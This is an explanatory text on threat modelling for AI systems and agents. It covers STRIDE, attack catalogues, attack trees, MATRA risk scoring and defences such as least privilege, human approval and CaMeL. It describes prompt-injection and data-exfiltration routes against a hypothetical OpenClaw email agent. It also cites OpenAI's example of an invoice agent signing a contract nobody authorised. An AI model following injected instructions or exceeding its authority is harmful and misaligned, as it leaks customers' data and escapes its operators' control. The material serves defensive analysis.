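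Mauri and Damiani rate both threats as medium risk, scoring tampering 4.4 and spoofing 4.0 on a ten-point scale. Their method doesn't cover the choice of controls, but the analysis suggests signing each label together with its measurement as soon as the platform adds the label. That would protect the labels from then on, but it would not help if the program or person assigning them had already got them wrong.

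The example also shows a gap in the method's lookup table. Mauri and Damiani list only authenticity and integrity for labelled data, although they define confidentiality in terms of the entries in a labelled training set. The same row omits availability, although they describe adding so many random examples that no useful model can result as an attack on availability. Leaving out confidentiality may do little harm for voltage readings, but a shop that relied on that row when training a model on customers' emails could overlook the risk that the model might reveal them.

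von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, object that an analyst has to do the mapping by hand, and that Mauri and Damiani tested it on one case without any users. The manual work does have an advantage. The weakness in the labels came to light because somebody asked at what point the signature was added, which no general table of assets could have shown.

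### Where the model goes on the diagram

In *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2025), Jaal and Bahsi keep ordinary STRIDE and concentrate on diagramming a system's machine-learning parts properly. They criticise a later version of STRIDE-AI for using non-standard diagrams and for requiring knowledge of safety engineering that many security staff lack.

Jaal and Bahsi's example is a healthcare system in which sensors send patients' blood sugar, heart rate and oxygen levels to a central service. The service queries a model and passes the predictions to doctors and patients. Their diagram has 10 processes, 2 data stores, 25 data flows and 2 outside parties. Data preparation, training, tuning and performance monitoring each appear as a process. The model sits in a registry, which they draw as a data store.

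This last choice strongly affects which threats the team considers. Jaal and Bahsi found that an earlier analysis of a mobile health system had drawn the whole model as an outside party. The STRIDE table lists only spoofing and repudiation for outside parties, so an analyst following it would have no reason to ask whether somebody could steal the model or replace it with a malicious one. Drawing the registry as a data store prompts the analyst to consider both threats.

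The online shop could easily make the same mistake, because it probably rents its language model from another company. The shop can reasonably draw that company as an outside party, since it does not control the company's servers. But the shop's own code for assembling prompts and running tools is a process and needs all six questions. If the shop drew that code as part of the outside party, it would ask only two questions about the code that handles strangers' text.

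The machine-learning part of the healthcare diagram has four processes, one store and nine flows, which makes 54 cells by the standard table. Jaal and Bahsi skip three of the flows because both ends lie within the same trust boundary. They assume, for example, that the organisation's procedures protect the trained model as it moves from training to tuning. Microsoft's article gives flows within a boundary less attention but doesn't exclude them, because the designer may be wrong about where the components run.

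Jaal and Bahsi ended up with 18 threats to the machine-learning assets. Eight were attacks on learning, such as poisoned training data, and ten were conventional, such as flooding the model with queries. One kind often enables the other. An eavesdropper who collects queries and predictions commits a conventional breach of confidentiality, but can then use them to train a substitute model and design evasion attacks on it.

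Jaal and Bahsi then asked four experts to review the result. All four agreed that the threats were relevant, but three suggested additions, including rogue employees, privilege escalation and backdoors. Jaal and Bahsi replied that these additions were not specific to machine learning, but conceded that privilege escalation and insiders should be reconsidered and that backdoors could also target assets in model development. With only four reviewers, it is hard to say how much the method missed.

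### Whether six categories are enough

Jaal and Bahsi also used published lists of attacks, so the eight attacks on learning they found are not evidence that STRIDE alone would have led analysts to them. Shostack wrote in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, that he would not generally expect a STRIDE-centred analysis to discover perturbation attacks unless the analysts had special training. These are evasion attacks, such as altering a picture of a cat so that Husky AI takes it for a husky.

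Shostack's post discusses a Microsoft example in which an attacker adds noise to an X-ray so that a healthy scan looks abnormal. Microsoft had said the attack needed no special privileges, but Shostack sketched the system and disagreed. Even an attacker with a copy of the X-ray would need permission to write to the hospital's image store before the altered version could reach the model. Replacing a patient's scan is ordinary tampering, and an analyst with a diagram of the system has a good chance of finding the threat.

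Husky AI is harder because visitors upload their own pictures. Someone who alters a cat picture before uploading it has not touched anybody else's data, so the attack doesn't fit the usual meaning of "tampering". An analyst who reaches the cell for tampering with the upload may ask whether an attacker could change a picture on its way to the server. If the connection is encrypted, the analyst will answer no, move on and miss the attack, despite having considered the right cell.

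Published methods also disagree about where evasion belongs:

| Source | Where evasion goes |
| --- | --- |
| Marshall and colleagues | Elevation of privilege if the attacker wants a particular label; denial of service if any wrong label will do |
| Jaal and Bahsi | Tampering with the flow of queries to the model |
| Mauri and Damiani | Attacks on raw data, which they link to spoofing, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege |

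Marshall and colleagues are inconsistent in their entry on perturbation attacks. They write that the result of such an attack isn't necessarily an elevation of privilege, then give "Remote Elevation of Privilege" as its traditional parallel, on the grounds that the attacker now controls the model. They put a question mark after their parallel for model stealing. They class membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data, as a privacy problem rather than a security one.

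Such disagreements matter because engineers use the categories to choose standard remedies, not only to jog their memories. For tampering, an engineer may add encryption or a digital signature, but neither stops the altered cat picture. For elevation of privilege, the natural response is to tighten permissions, but the visitor already has permission to upload pictures. The team needs to know how the attack works before it can choose a useful control.

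Some people therefore want to extend STRIDE. ASTRIDE, for example, adds a category for attacks specific to AI agents. This adds little work, since one more question for each of the 10 processes in the earlier example would raise the count from 166 to 176. The extra question would also remind an analyst that something unusual may happen at a model. But the new category is defined by the target of an attack rather than the kind of harm, so it will overlap with the other six. An analyst who has never heard of prompt injection also won't discover it from the category's name.

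Mauri and Damiani keep STRIDE's six letters but redefine the properties behind them, which gives analysts more specific questions to ask. Shostack was inclined to treat the new attacks as subsets of STRIDE, but left open whether a new set of categories would work better. According to a notice on his *Threat Trees* appendix, a second edition of his book, subtitled *Designing for Security in an AI World*, is due in January 2027.

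Analysts can fit most known attacks into the six categories if they stretch them far enough, but that is a weak reason to think people will find the attacks by using the categories. Shostack's doubt seems right on this narrower point, and the analyses above support it, since those that cover attacks on learning also drew on the research literature. STRIDE also has no obvious place for harmful mistakes that involve no attacker, such as the shop's assistant inventing a refund policy.

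### How catalogues record known attacks

Applying a STRIDE category requires knowledge of specific attacks, which a catalogue supplies. The 2019 guidance by Marshall and colleagues includes a short catalogue of eleven kinds of attack. Its entry on model inversion explains that an attacker can reconstruct private training data by searching for the inputs that make the model most confident. The entry recommends strong access control and a limit on queries, and rates the severity as "important", rising to "critical" if the attacker can extract personal data. An engineer who has never studied machine learning can compare this entry with a real system.

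Catalogues draw on different kinds of evidence. According to Mauri and Damiani, Microsoft based its list on attacks in the research literature, while the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning identified 78 risks by analysing a generic machine-learning system. An entry may therefore describe something criminals have done, researchers have demonstrated or an expert considers possible. A team should check which it is before deciding how much the entry matters.

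MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, drawn from real incidents, demonstrations by security teams and academic results. It comes from the US research organisation MITRE and is a companion to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional attacks. ATLAS organises attacks by tactic, which is what the attacker wants to achieve at a particular stage, and by technique, which is a way of achieving it. This arrangement suits a team that wants to follow an attack from first access to final damage, a task for which STRIDE per element is poorly suited.

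Other catalogues are organised differently. The software-security foundation OWASP publishes lists of leading risks, each short enough for a team to go through in a meeting, including a 2025 edition for language-model applications and a 2026 edition for agents. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, organises threats by asset and by stage of the life cycle. MAESTRO, from an industry body called the Cloud Security Alliance, divides an agent system into layers, which helps a team assign each part of the review to the people who know it best. Somebody still has to consider attacks that cross layers.

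The shop would need both OWASP lists, since its assistant is a language-model application that also acts through tools. It should note in its threat model which editions it used, because later editions may add threats.

### ThreatFinderAI: from a diagram to a list

Matching a diagram against several catalogues by hand is tedious. ThreatFinderAI, a tool built by von der Assen and colleagues, automates much of the matching. The user first chooses a key asset and the property that matters most, such as the confidentiality of customer data. The user then draws the system with a set of 72 ready-made symbols, each for a particular kind of AI asset, such as training data or a trained model.

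The automation is possible because the symbols in ThreatFinderAI carry machine-readable labels, unlike the shapes in an ordinary drawing program. The symbol for a set of pictures, for example, can be labelled as training data. The developers converted ENISA's report, MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP AI Exchange, a larger OWASP collection, into graphs that link threats to kinds of assets and stages of the life cycle. The tool reads the labels from the diagram, looks up the linked threats and highlights those that affect the key asset. The user decides which threats are relevant, and the tool then looks up possible controls. It can also estimate financial losses from figures that the user supplies.

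A law firm wanted a language model to draft objection letters from its customer records and from case files that another company supplied. The tool found ten assets in the diagram, four of which mattered for confidentiality. It suggested six threats to the customer records. The architect removed those that arise only during model development, because the firm would not train the model on its data. Three remained: customer data could leak through the prompt, appear in the output, or be stolen from the customer database.

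The firm already knew about the danger to its database, so it concentrated on the prompt and the output. It considered removing personal details before they reached the model, keeping logs and having a person review each letter. The architect reached these sensible measures without previous knowledge of the OWASP AI Exchange.

But the architect had set the case files aside because they came from another company and were not critical assets. Files like these can carry an indirect prompt injection, which is not mentioned in any of the three remaining threats. Analysts who start from what is worth protecting can overlook a low-value asset that an attacker can write to.

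### What the user evaluation found

Von der Assen and colleagues also tested whether people without security training could use the tool. Four experts first made a threat model of a platform for sharing and analysing clinical data. They searched industry reports and academic papers by hand and identified 44 threats. ThreatFinderAI's collection contained 96 threats, including all 44.

Seven participants then watched a video tutorial and used the tool to model the same platform. None reported any knowledge of cybersecurity, and only two had practical experience with AI. The experts judged that four had identified all the relevant threats: the two data scientists, a software graduate and, to the researchers' surprise, a pharmacist who had struggled to identify the assets. The other three were a second software graduate, an information-systems graduate and a lawyer.

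Participants also rated the tool on a standard usability scale from 0 to 100. Their scores ranged from 45 to 85 and averaged about 62, which von der Assen and colleagues call acceptable. One of the data scientists gave it 55 and disliked the diagram editor.

These results are encouraging for such a small test, but they show less than the researchers suggest. They claim in their summary that participants identified all potential threats, although three of the seven did not. Participants also chose from a collection that already contained every threat the experts had found, so anyone who selected all 96 would have missed none of them. Von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that users still had to discard less relevant threats, but do not report how many irrelevant ones remained in the finished models. The test also had no comparison group using STRIDE or reading the catalogues directly, so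 it cannot show how much the tool helped.

### Using categories and catalogues together

The pharmacist's result illustrates the main advantage of a catalogue, which is that recognising a threat on a list takes less expertise than thinking of it. But a catalogue cannot contain an attack that nobody has reported, and its entries reflect what researchers and companies choose to publish, which may differ from the attacks a small shop faces.

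STRIDE's categories depend less on past attacks than catalogues do. Kohnfelder and Garg defined elevation of privilege in 1999, before anyone was connecting language models to customer databases, but the category still applies to the shop's assistant. Asking how someone could gain privileges through the assistant leads to a useful discussion of whose authority it uses when it acts on an email. The answers still depend on who does the analysis. Scandariato and colleagues found that students overlooked many threats even when they had the categories and threat trees to consult.

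Some methods therefore combine the two. *ISADM* (2025) integrates STRIDE with the ATT&CK catalogue, though not specifically for AI systems. A team can do something similar with a spreadsheet. Starting with the STRIDE cells is probably better, because people who start with a long list may stop thinking at the end of it. The team can then compare its answers with a catalogue and investigate every entry it missed.

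An entry may be missing because it does not apply, in which case the team should write down why. The team may also have misunderstood a category, as with the altered cat picture, or the diagram may be wrong. Suppose the shop's team reads a catalogue entry about instructions hidden in documents and asks who can write to the assistant's document store. An engineer remembers that a supplier's product descriptions go into it every night. The diagram omits that flow, so no STRIDE cell covers it. The team adds the supplier and the flow, which creates five more cells to examine.

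## Attack trees and the ranking of risks

A threat list made with STRIDE or a catalogue can contain hundreds of entries, most of which describe one event in one part of the system. The team still has to work out which events combine to cause serious harm, and which threats to deal with first. Attack trees show how events combine. Teams usually rank threats by multiplying likelihood by impact, a practice that Microsoft now rejects for very large AI systems.

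### From a harmful outcome down to its steps

An attack tree starts with the outcome an attacker wants and works backwards. Schneier explained the idea with a safe. The root, at the top of the tree, is the goal of opening the safe. The branches below it are four ways to do so: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. Each becomes a smaller goal with its own branches. For example, an attacker can learn the combination by finding it written down or by getting it from the owner.

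Most branches are alternatives, so the attacker needs only one of them to work. Schneier calls the point above them an OR node. At an AND node, every step below must succeed. For example, to learn the combination by eavesdropping, an attacker has to listen to the owner's conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it.

The type of node determines how a team calculates its value. If the team marks each of the lowest steps as possible or impossible, an OR node is possible when at least one of its branches is, and an AND node only when all of them are. If the team estimates costs instead, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs as much as all its branches combined.

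A team can use these rules to work out how much a control helps overall. In one of Schneier's examples, the cheapest way to open a safe without special equipment is to bribe somebody who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, so that a bribe would cost $80,000, the cost of the cheapest such attack rises only to $60,000, because the attacker can threaten the person instead. A team that considered only the bribe would overestimate the benefit of the pay rise by $20,000.

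The attacker's character matters too. Schneier expects organised criminals to risk prison, but a bored graduate student studying a system's security probably won't bribe anyone. The team can ignore branches its attackers would not use, if it has described those attackers correctly.

To build a tree, a team chooses an attacker's goal, lists every attack they can think of that could achieve it, and does the same for each new branch. Someone else then adds any attacks the team missed. Schneier thought this might take several months for a complex system, but the tree can be reused. For example, his tree for reading a PGP-encrypted message is one branch of a larger tree for reading a message sent between two Windows computers.

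Shostack notes in his 2014 book that a team can also use trees to organise threats found by other methods. The online shop could take "a reply contains another customer's address" from its STRIDE list and make it the root. A stolen database password and an injected email would be alternatives below it. The injected email would be an AND node, since the attack succeeds only if the email changes what the assistant does and the address reaches somebody who should not have it.

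### A malicious customer and an OpenClaw agent

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers et al., 2026) adapts attack trees to AI agents and adds a scoring method. It draws much of its approach from NIST's general guide to risk assessment. The analyst draws a data flow diagram and lists the assets. The people responsible for the system then judge how bad it would be if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Each serious loss becomes the root of a tree.

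The example uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can run commands, browse the web, edit files, send messages and keep a long-term memory. A hypothetical developer runs an online booking platform alone and instructs the agent through the chat app Telegram. An email plugin lets the agent read and answer customers' support messages. The agent can also query the platform's live database, which the website, the payment system and the reports all share. By default, the agent's commands run without a sandbox.

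Van hamme and colleagues identify seven assets in this deployment and derive nine harmful outcomes from them. They keep only threat sources with a credible motive and a way to gain access: a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider, and accidents such as the agent corrupting booking records.

They work through one outcome in most detail, in which a malicious customer obtains other customers' personal data and bookings. The customer does not have to break into anything, because the support address accepts email from anyone. With the routes named only by type, the tree looks like this:

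- Outcome: the customer obtains other customers' data (needs both objectives)
  - Objective: redirect the agent
    - Instructions in a support email
  - Objective: get the data out (any one route is enough)
    - A command that contacts an outside server
    - An outgoing email
    - An image in the agent's chat reply, which Telegram loads automatically
    - A link in the chat reply, which the developer has to click

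In the full method, techniques come between objectives and routes. A technique is a general kind of attack that a catalogue might list, such as indirect prompt injection. A route, which Van hamme and colleagues call a vector, is a technique applied at a particular place in this system. For example, prompt injection through the support address is a route that exists here only because the developer installed the email plugin.

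### The lookup tables

The analyst scores each route in two steps. The first compares the attacker's capability with the skill that the route demands, and gives a rating called capability fit:

| Attacker's capability | Route needs low skill | Route needs moderate skill | Route needs high skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | High | Moderate | Low |
| Moderate | High | High | Moderate |
| High | High | High | High |

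The malicious customer has low capability. They are therefore a high fit for an easy route and a low fit for a difficult one.

The analyst then judges how likely the route is to succeed against the controls already in place. Van hamme and colleagues call this residual success likelihood. It is high if no control applies to the route, and effective controls lower it. A second table combines it with the capability fit to give the likelihood of the route:

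| Capability fit | Low residual success | Moderate residual success | High residual success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

The next step is to combine the routes. An attacker will choose the easiest route to an objective, so the objective takes the highest likelihood among its routes. Every objective has to succeed, so the whole outcome takes the lowest likelihood among its objectives:

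> likelihood of the outcome = the minimum, across objectives, of the maximum likelihood within each objective

This is Schneier's rule for possible and impossible steps, with a third grade added between them.

The last table combines the likelihood of the outcome with its impact. Low impact means limited harm and quick recovery. Moderate impact means noticeable losses and recovery that takes effort. High impact means major disruption, large losses or serious damage to reputation, and recovery may be long or impossible.

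| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 1 (very low risk) | 2 (low) | 3 (moderate) |
| Moderate | 2 (low) | 4 (moderate) | 6 (high) |
| High | 3 (moderate) | 6 (high) | 9 (very high) |

Each score is the product of two numbers, with low counting as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3.

### Scoring the theft of customer data

Van hamme and colleagues rate the impact of this outcome as high because of the regulatory consequences of disclosing personal data. They score it with the default settings and again with a sandbox that has no network access. To reduce the score to 3, they suggest restricting the addresses to which the agent can send email, and removing or rewriting any links in its replies that contain encoded data.

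With these controls, they rate every route for getting the data out as low. In the second lookup table, a route can fall from high to low only if the capability fit is moderate. The working below therefore uses a moderate fit for all four of these routes, meaning each demands moderate skill from the low-capability customer. For the injected email, a moderate or high fit gives the same result.

| Route | Default | Sandbox only | Sandbox, restricted recipients and cleaned links |
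| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions in a support email | High | High | High |
| Command contacting an outside server | High | Low | Low |
| Outgoing email | High | High | Low |
| Image that loads automatically | High | High | Low |
| Link that needs a click | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

The link starts at moderate because the developer might not click it. The scores follow from the rows:

> Default: min(high, max(high, high, high, moderate)) = high, and 3 × 3 = 9
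>
> Sandbox only: min(high, max(low, high, high, moderate)) = high, and 3 × 3 = 9
>
> All three controls: min(high, max(low, low, low, low)) = low, and 1 × 3 = 3

The sandbox does not change the score because the attacker can switch to another route, which is also why the pay rise helped less than expected with the safe. The sandbox blocks commands that contact outside servers, but OpenClaw's messaging tool doesn't run inside it, so the attacker can use email or an image in the chat instead. The likelihood of the injection itself stays high in all three cases because the agent is supposed to read customers' email, and no control in this example prevents it from following the instructions it finds there.

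The sandbox does remove one of the attacker's routes. Van hamme and colleagues therefore recommend also assessing the full attack surface, which includes every feasible route as well as the easiest. But their abstract overstates their results when it presents network sandboxing as a control whose risk reduction they quantify. They score three outcomes in detail, and a sandbox alone changes none of those scores.

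### What the 3 depends on

The final score holds only if the developer keeps the sandbox on. Without it, the route through an outside server returns to high, which brings the maximum for that objective back to high and the risk back to 9. The sandbox must also let the agent reach the database to do its job. A container with no network would normally block that connection, so a real deployment would need another path.

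Data could also leave through the agent's browser. Van hamme and colleagues note that the browser runs outside the sandbox and that network isolation does not block routes through it. Restricting email recipients and cleaning chat replies would not obviously stop the browser from sending data to a website. If a browser route stayed at high, the total would still be 9, however well the other controls worked.

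The list of permitted recipients is harder to get right, because the attacker is a customer and the email plugin exists to answer customers. A list with every customer's address lets the agent send the stolen records to the attacker as an ordinary reply, but a list without customers stops the agent from doing support. The online shop avoids much of this difficulty because its database returns only the verified sender's records, so a hijacked agent has little to disclose in its reply.

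The score also depends on ratings that reasonable people could dispute. Van hamme and colleagues write that the attack needs no technical sophistication beyond a convincing message with embedded instructions. That sounds more like low skill than moderate. If the routes out need only low skill, the customer's capability fit is high, and even low residual success gives a moderate likelihood:

> 2 × 3 = 6

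Changing the attacker has the same effect. The competitor in the study has moderate capability and can also email the support address. The competitor's capability fit is high for routes that need moderate skill, so the same three controls again leave a risk of 6. The developer could truthfully report a score of 3, but should not treat it as the risk from everyone who can write to the agent.

Another of the study's outcomes raises a similar doubt. The competitor plants instructions on a web page that lead the agent to run a database query so demanding that it disrupts the booking platform. Limits on queries reduce the risk from 9 to 3. Under the lookup tables, a route used by a moderately capable attacker can fall from high to low only if it needs high skill. But people can write very slow queries by accident, and a lower skill rating would make the final score 6 here too.

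### Coarse scales and expert judgement

Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their likelihoods rest on expert judgement. They chose coarse scales to limit how far an analyst's opinion can affect the result, and they record a rating for every node so that others can check it. This is an advantage over giving only an overall score, because a reader who disagrees with a score of 3 can find the rating behind it, change it and recalculate.

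Coarse scales also make the results change in large steps. In the examples above, moving one skill rating by one grade doubles the risk from 3 to 6. The study does not test whether two analysts would independently give the same ratings, or check the ratings by attacking a running agent. Van hamme and colleagues suggest using results from attack tests or operating logs to improve the ratings.

The impact grades are defined in words, but the likelihood grades have no probabilities attached. A "low" likelihood could mean that one malicious email in a hundred succeeds, or one in a million. It could also refer to a single email or to a year of them. Suppose each email has a 2% chance of success and an attacker sends 100. If the attempts are independent and nobody notices, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87% (1 − 0.98^100).

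The rule for combining routes is another simplification. Van hamme and colleagues admit that it may underestimate the risk when several moderate routes interact. Suppose there are three ways to get the data out, each with an independent 30% chance of working. The maximum is 30%, but the chance that at least one works is much higher:

> 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

Across objectives, the rule can err in the opposite direction. If the attacker has a 50% chance of redirecting the agent and an independent 50% chance of getting the data out, both succeed only 25% of the time, but the rule takes the minimum, which is 50%. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. Real steps are also rarely independent. For example, an agent that has followed one injected instruction may well follow the next.

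Looking at the full attack surface helps with the problem of several moderate routes, because the analyst can see all of them. But the study leaves a formula for combining them to future work. The more basic limit is that the tree contains only attacks that the analyst knows or the catalogues list. When somebody discovers a new technique, the tree's structure at least makes it easy to find the objectives the technique affects.

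### Whether to multiply likelihood by impact

The last step in MATRA follows a long tradition in risk management, but some practitioners think the tradition is a mistake even for ordinary software. According to AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Speaker Calls Traditional Risk Management a Waste of Time* (2025), a brief second-hand report of a conference talk, Shostack argued that most organisations lack the data to make such calculations meaningful.

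Microsoft argues that, for AI systems that run at massive scale, multiplying a high impact by a low likelihood often creates "false comfort" and encourages people to dismiss severe risks as unlikely. It recommends prioritizing threats by impact and using likelihood to shape the response.

To see why scale matters, imagine an assistant that people use three billion times a day and that gives dangerous medical advice once in every million uses:

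> 3,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 3,000 cases a day

An analyst who hears "one in a million" might rate the likelihood as low. A high-impact failure would then score 3, the same as a trivial fault that happens constantly. If the online shop's assistant answers 200 emails a day and fails severely on one in a million, the shop would expect one such failure every 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years.

The multiplication itself is not to blame for the first analyst's mistake. They used the chance of failure in a single use when they needed the number of failures in a period. It is almost certain that the large assistant will fail at least once today, so an analyst who asked about the whole day would rate the likelihood as high and get a score of 9. Expected harm, calculated properly, already accounts for scale:

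> expected harm per day = uses per day × failures per use × harm per failure

Microsoft's point about scale is therefore a better reason to state the period and the number of uses next to every likelihood than to leave likelihood out of the ranking.

A better argument for putting impact first is that rare failures are hard to measure. A team needs about three million independent tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million. Few teams will run that many for every threat, so a rating of "low" may mean only that nobody has seen the failure yet. Attackers make the estimate even less reliable, because a failure that ordinary users encounter once in a million uses may be far more common for somebody looking for the wording that causes it.

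The ranking also depends on the numbers assigned to the grades. If low, moderate and high count as 1, 2 and 3, and likelihood is multiplied by impact, a threat of moderate likelihood and moderate impact scores 4 and outranks one of low likelihood and high impact, which scores 3. If high impact counted as 10 instead, the second threat would score 10 and rank first. A value of 3 may be too low, since losing a whole customer database could easily be more than three times as bad as a minor inconvenience.

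But ranking by impact alone gives the developer with the booking platform little help in deciding where to start. Of the nine outcomes that Van hamme and colleagues identified, eight have high impact, so Microsoft's rule would put all eight at the top. A control that only makes a leak less likely also leaves the leak's impact unchanged, so the developer cannot use an impact rating to judge whether that control was worth adding.

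Microsoft still considers likelihood when choosing how to respond to a failure. A rare, severe failure might go to a person for review, while a frequent one needs automatic controls that can handle the volume. This choice also requires a count of failures, because one that is rare per use can still be far too common for manual review. If each of the large assistant's 3,000 daily cases took a reviewer ten minutes, review would take 500 hours a day, or about 63 people working eight-hour days.

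Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, a page of guidance for engineers, advises teams to assess impact and likelihood together to inform the response plan, but does not tell them to rank by impact first.

### When each rule works better

The product of likelihood and impact is most useful when a team compares controls for the same outcome and the same attacker. The developer can see from the sequence 9, 9, 3 that a sandbox alone will not protect the customer data. The developer could also see this from the tree without any numbers, since it shows which routes are still open. The numbers help more when the developer has several high-impact threats and time to deal with only one this week.

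Impact should come before likelihood when harm would be irreversible, when the likelihood is mostly a guess, or when so many people use the system that rare failures happen every day. Microsoft wants an explicit response plan for every threat and does not accept "low likelihood" as a reason to go without one. Small organisations could sensibly follow this advice for their worst outcomes, even though they have too few users for rare failures to happen daily.

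Suppose the shop's assistant gives a wrong delivery date in one reply out of 100 and reveals another customer's address in one out of 10,000. At 200 replies a day, that means two wrong dates every day and one leaked address about every 50 days. An analyst might rate the wrong dates as high likelihood and low impact, and the leaks as low likelihood and high impact. Both would score 3. Ranking by impact puts the leaks first, which seems right, since the shop can correct a wrong date but cannot undo a leak. The daily count is still useful, because two wrong dates a day are enough to justify checking delivery dates automatically.

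Ranking threats too early can also do harm. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Focus on high priority threats(?)* warns that the threats people prioritise may be the ones that come to mind first. The shop's team would probably think of stolen passwords before a supplier's product descriptions, which also end up in the assistant's prompt. If the team ranked its threats before finishing the diagram, it would not score the descriptions.

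## Choosing controls and stating what risk remains

After ranking its threats, a team has to choose one of Shostack's four responses to each: remove the feature behind the threat, or reduce, transfer or accept the risk. O'Reilly's *Trade-Offs When Addressing Threats*, a chapter of Shostack's 2014 book, advises teams to consider first whether a standard fix will work, because that is often faster than weighing the options.

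Even with a fix in place, the team has to judge what could still happen. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) has a useful measure, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. The online shop's email assistant can query only the verified sender's records, so its maximum completed effect is roughly one bad reply about that person's own orders. With an unrestricted refund tool, it would be a large payment to a stranger.

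The shop accepts the remaining risk if it can live with the outcome, and otherwise adds another control or removes the feature. Microsoft advises teams to rethink a feature they cannot defend without unacceptable harm, and warns against accepting the risk by default. Transferring a risk seldom deals with all of it, since an insurer can pay for a leak but cannot make the addresses secret again.

### The record of a decision

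The UK government's *Responding to and mitigating security risks* tells teams to record the reasoning behind each response as well as the response itself. OpenAI adds accountable owners and clear triggers for another review. Part of the shop's record might look like this:

| Threat | Decision and control | Owner | Test | Residual risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An email extracts another customer's address | Reduce: the database returns only the verified sender's records | Database engineer | Request a test customer's address from another account and check the database log | A forged sender address that passes the mail system's checks |
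| An email triggers a refund | Remove: the assistant has no refund tool | Product manager | Confirm that the payment service rejects the assistant's credentials | The assistant promises a refund in words |
| A leak leads to legal costs | Transfer: insurance | Finance manager | Check that the policy covers leaks caused by an AI agent | Harm to customers, and costs above the policy's limit |
| Replies sound stiff | Accept: the harm is small | Head of customer service | Read a sample every month | Some customers write again |

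The test for the leaked address includes the database log because the assistant may decline to give the address even when the database has just returned the record. A tester who read only the reply would miss the broken control.

The refund entry also needs a review trigger, such as a proposal to connect the assistant to the payment service.

### Recognising bad input or limiting what it can do

A team can reduce the risk from an injected email by trying to recognise the malicious text or by limiting what the assistant can do after reading it.

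*Engineering trust*, a March 2026 Help Net Security article by a security lead for Fitbit's health coach, recommends both. For detection, it suggests a small, fast language model that screens incoming text before the main agent reads it. Detection is attractive because the agent keeps all its tools, and ordinary customers notice nothing unless the filter raises a false alarm.

Attackers choose the wording of their attacks, so a low success rate for known attacks is weak evidence about the next one. Even for known attacks, rates vary widely between models. *AgentDojo*, a benchmark used in most of the research below, gives agents 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, and plants malicious instructions in the data they read. *ATrust* (2026) reports that these attacks succeeded against unprotected models at rates from 8% (Kimi-K2.5) to 51% (Qwen3-Coder). Attackers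 succeed more often when they adapt to a particular filter.

Limits on what an agent can do work even if an attack manipulates the model. In OpenAI's example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and a file in the repository contains instructions to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. The repository's rules block both changes, regardless of what the agent decides. The agent can propose a fix but cannot merge it into the main code. It may still waste time or propose something harmful, but the harm does not reach the live product.

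This is why recent threat models for agents rely mainly on limits. Like the shop's database restriction, these limits work however the attacker words the attack, and they also reduce the damage from some of the model's own mistakes. A filter is still worth having because it reduces the number of attacks that reach the limits.

### Least privilege and allow-lists

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access its task requires. An allow-list names the permitted actions or destinations and blocks everything else. A team applies both by listing the tools, records and destinations each task needs, issuing short-lived credentials only for those, and having the affected system check every request.

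Limits on an agent should be based on its task, because permission to use a tool can be far too broad. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The payment rules may allow both the vendor and the amount, but nobody has authorised the agent to sign a contract.

Least privilege stops an attacker from using tools or data that the task doesn't need, but the attacker can still misuse anything it does need. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tests a loose version called Tool Filter, in which the model itself discards unnecessary tools before starting. Successful injections on AgentDojo fell from 152 to 20. If the user's task involves sending email, the filter has to keep an email tool, which an attacker could still misuse.

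*Bounded Agents* (2026) tested firmer permission rules on AgentDojo with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Task completion fell by 8.6 percentage points, even with a simulated person approving actions that the rules had blocked only for lack of approval. Without that person, it would have fallen further.

### Human approval

An approval step pauses the agent before a consequential action and shows the proposed action to a person, so an injected instruction cannot complete that action unseen. But it cannot reverse earlier steps. OpenAI points out that requiring approval for outgoing messages does not undo the agent's reading of sensitive records or stop the data from leaving by another permitted route.

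The person reviewing requests is also a weak point, because somebody who has approved forty harmless ones may not read the next. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) call this confirmation fatigue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, but their experiments do not measure it and assume that a reviewer would stop every malicious action. If an employee at the shop spent 30 seconds checking each of 200 daily replies, the job would take 100 minutes. Because nearly every reply would be fine, the employee could get used to approving them without looking.

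OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. A request to "send Ana's address to an account that isn't hers" is much harder to approve by habit than a request to "allow the email tool".

If a perfect reviewer is always available, requiring approval takes up the reviewer's attention but doesn't reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Kolluri and colleagues found that without a reviewer, their ordinary agent, which used OpenAI's o3-mini model and needed approval for every consequential action, could finish only 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks. It needed about 48 approvals across all the tasks it completed.

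### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to use two language models with different privileges. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, explain the design and adapt it to agents that operate a computer through its screen. It works as follows:

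1. A planning model reads the trusted request and writes a complete program, before the system fetches any outside data.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, a second, quarantined model reads the text and returns a value. This model has no tools and cannot change the program.
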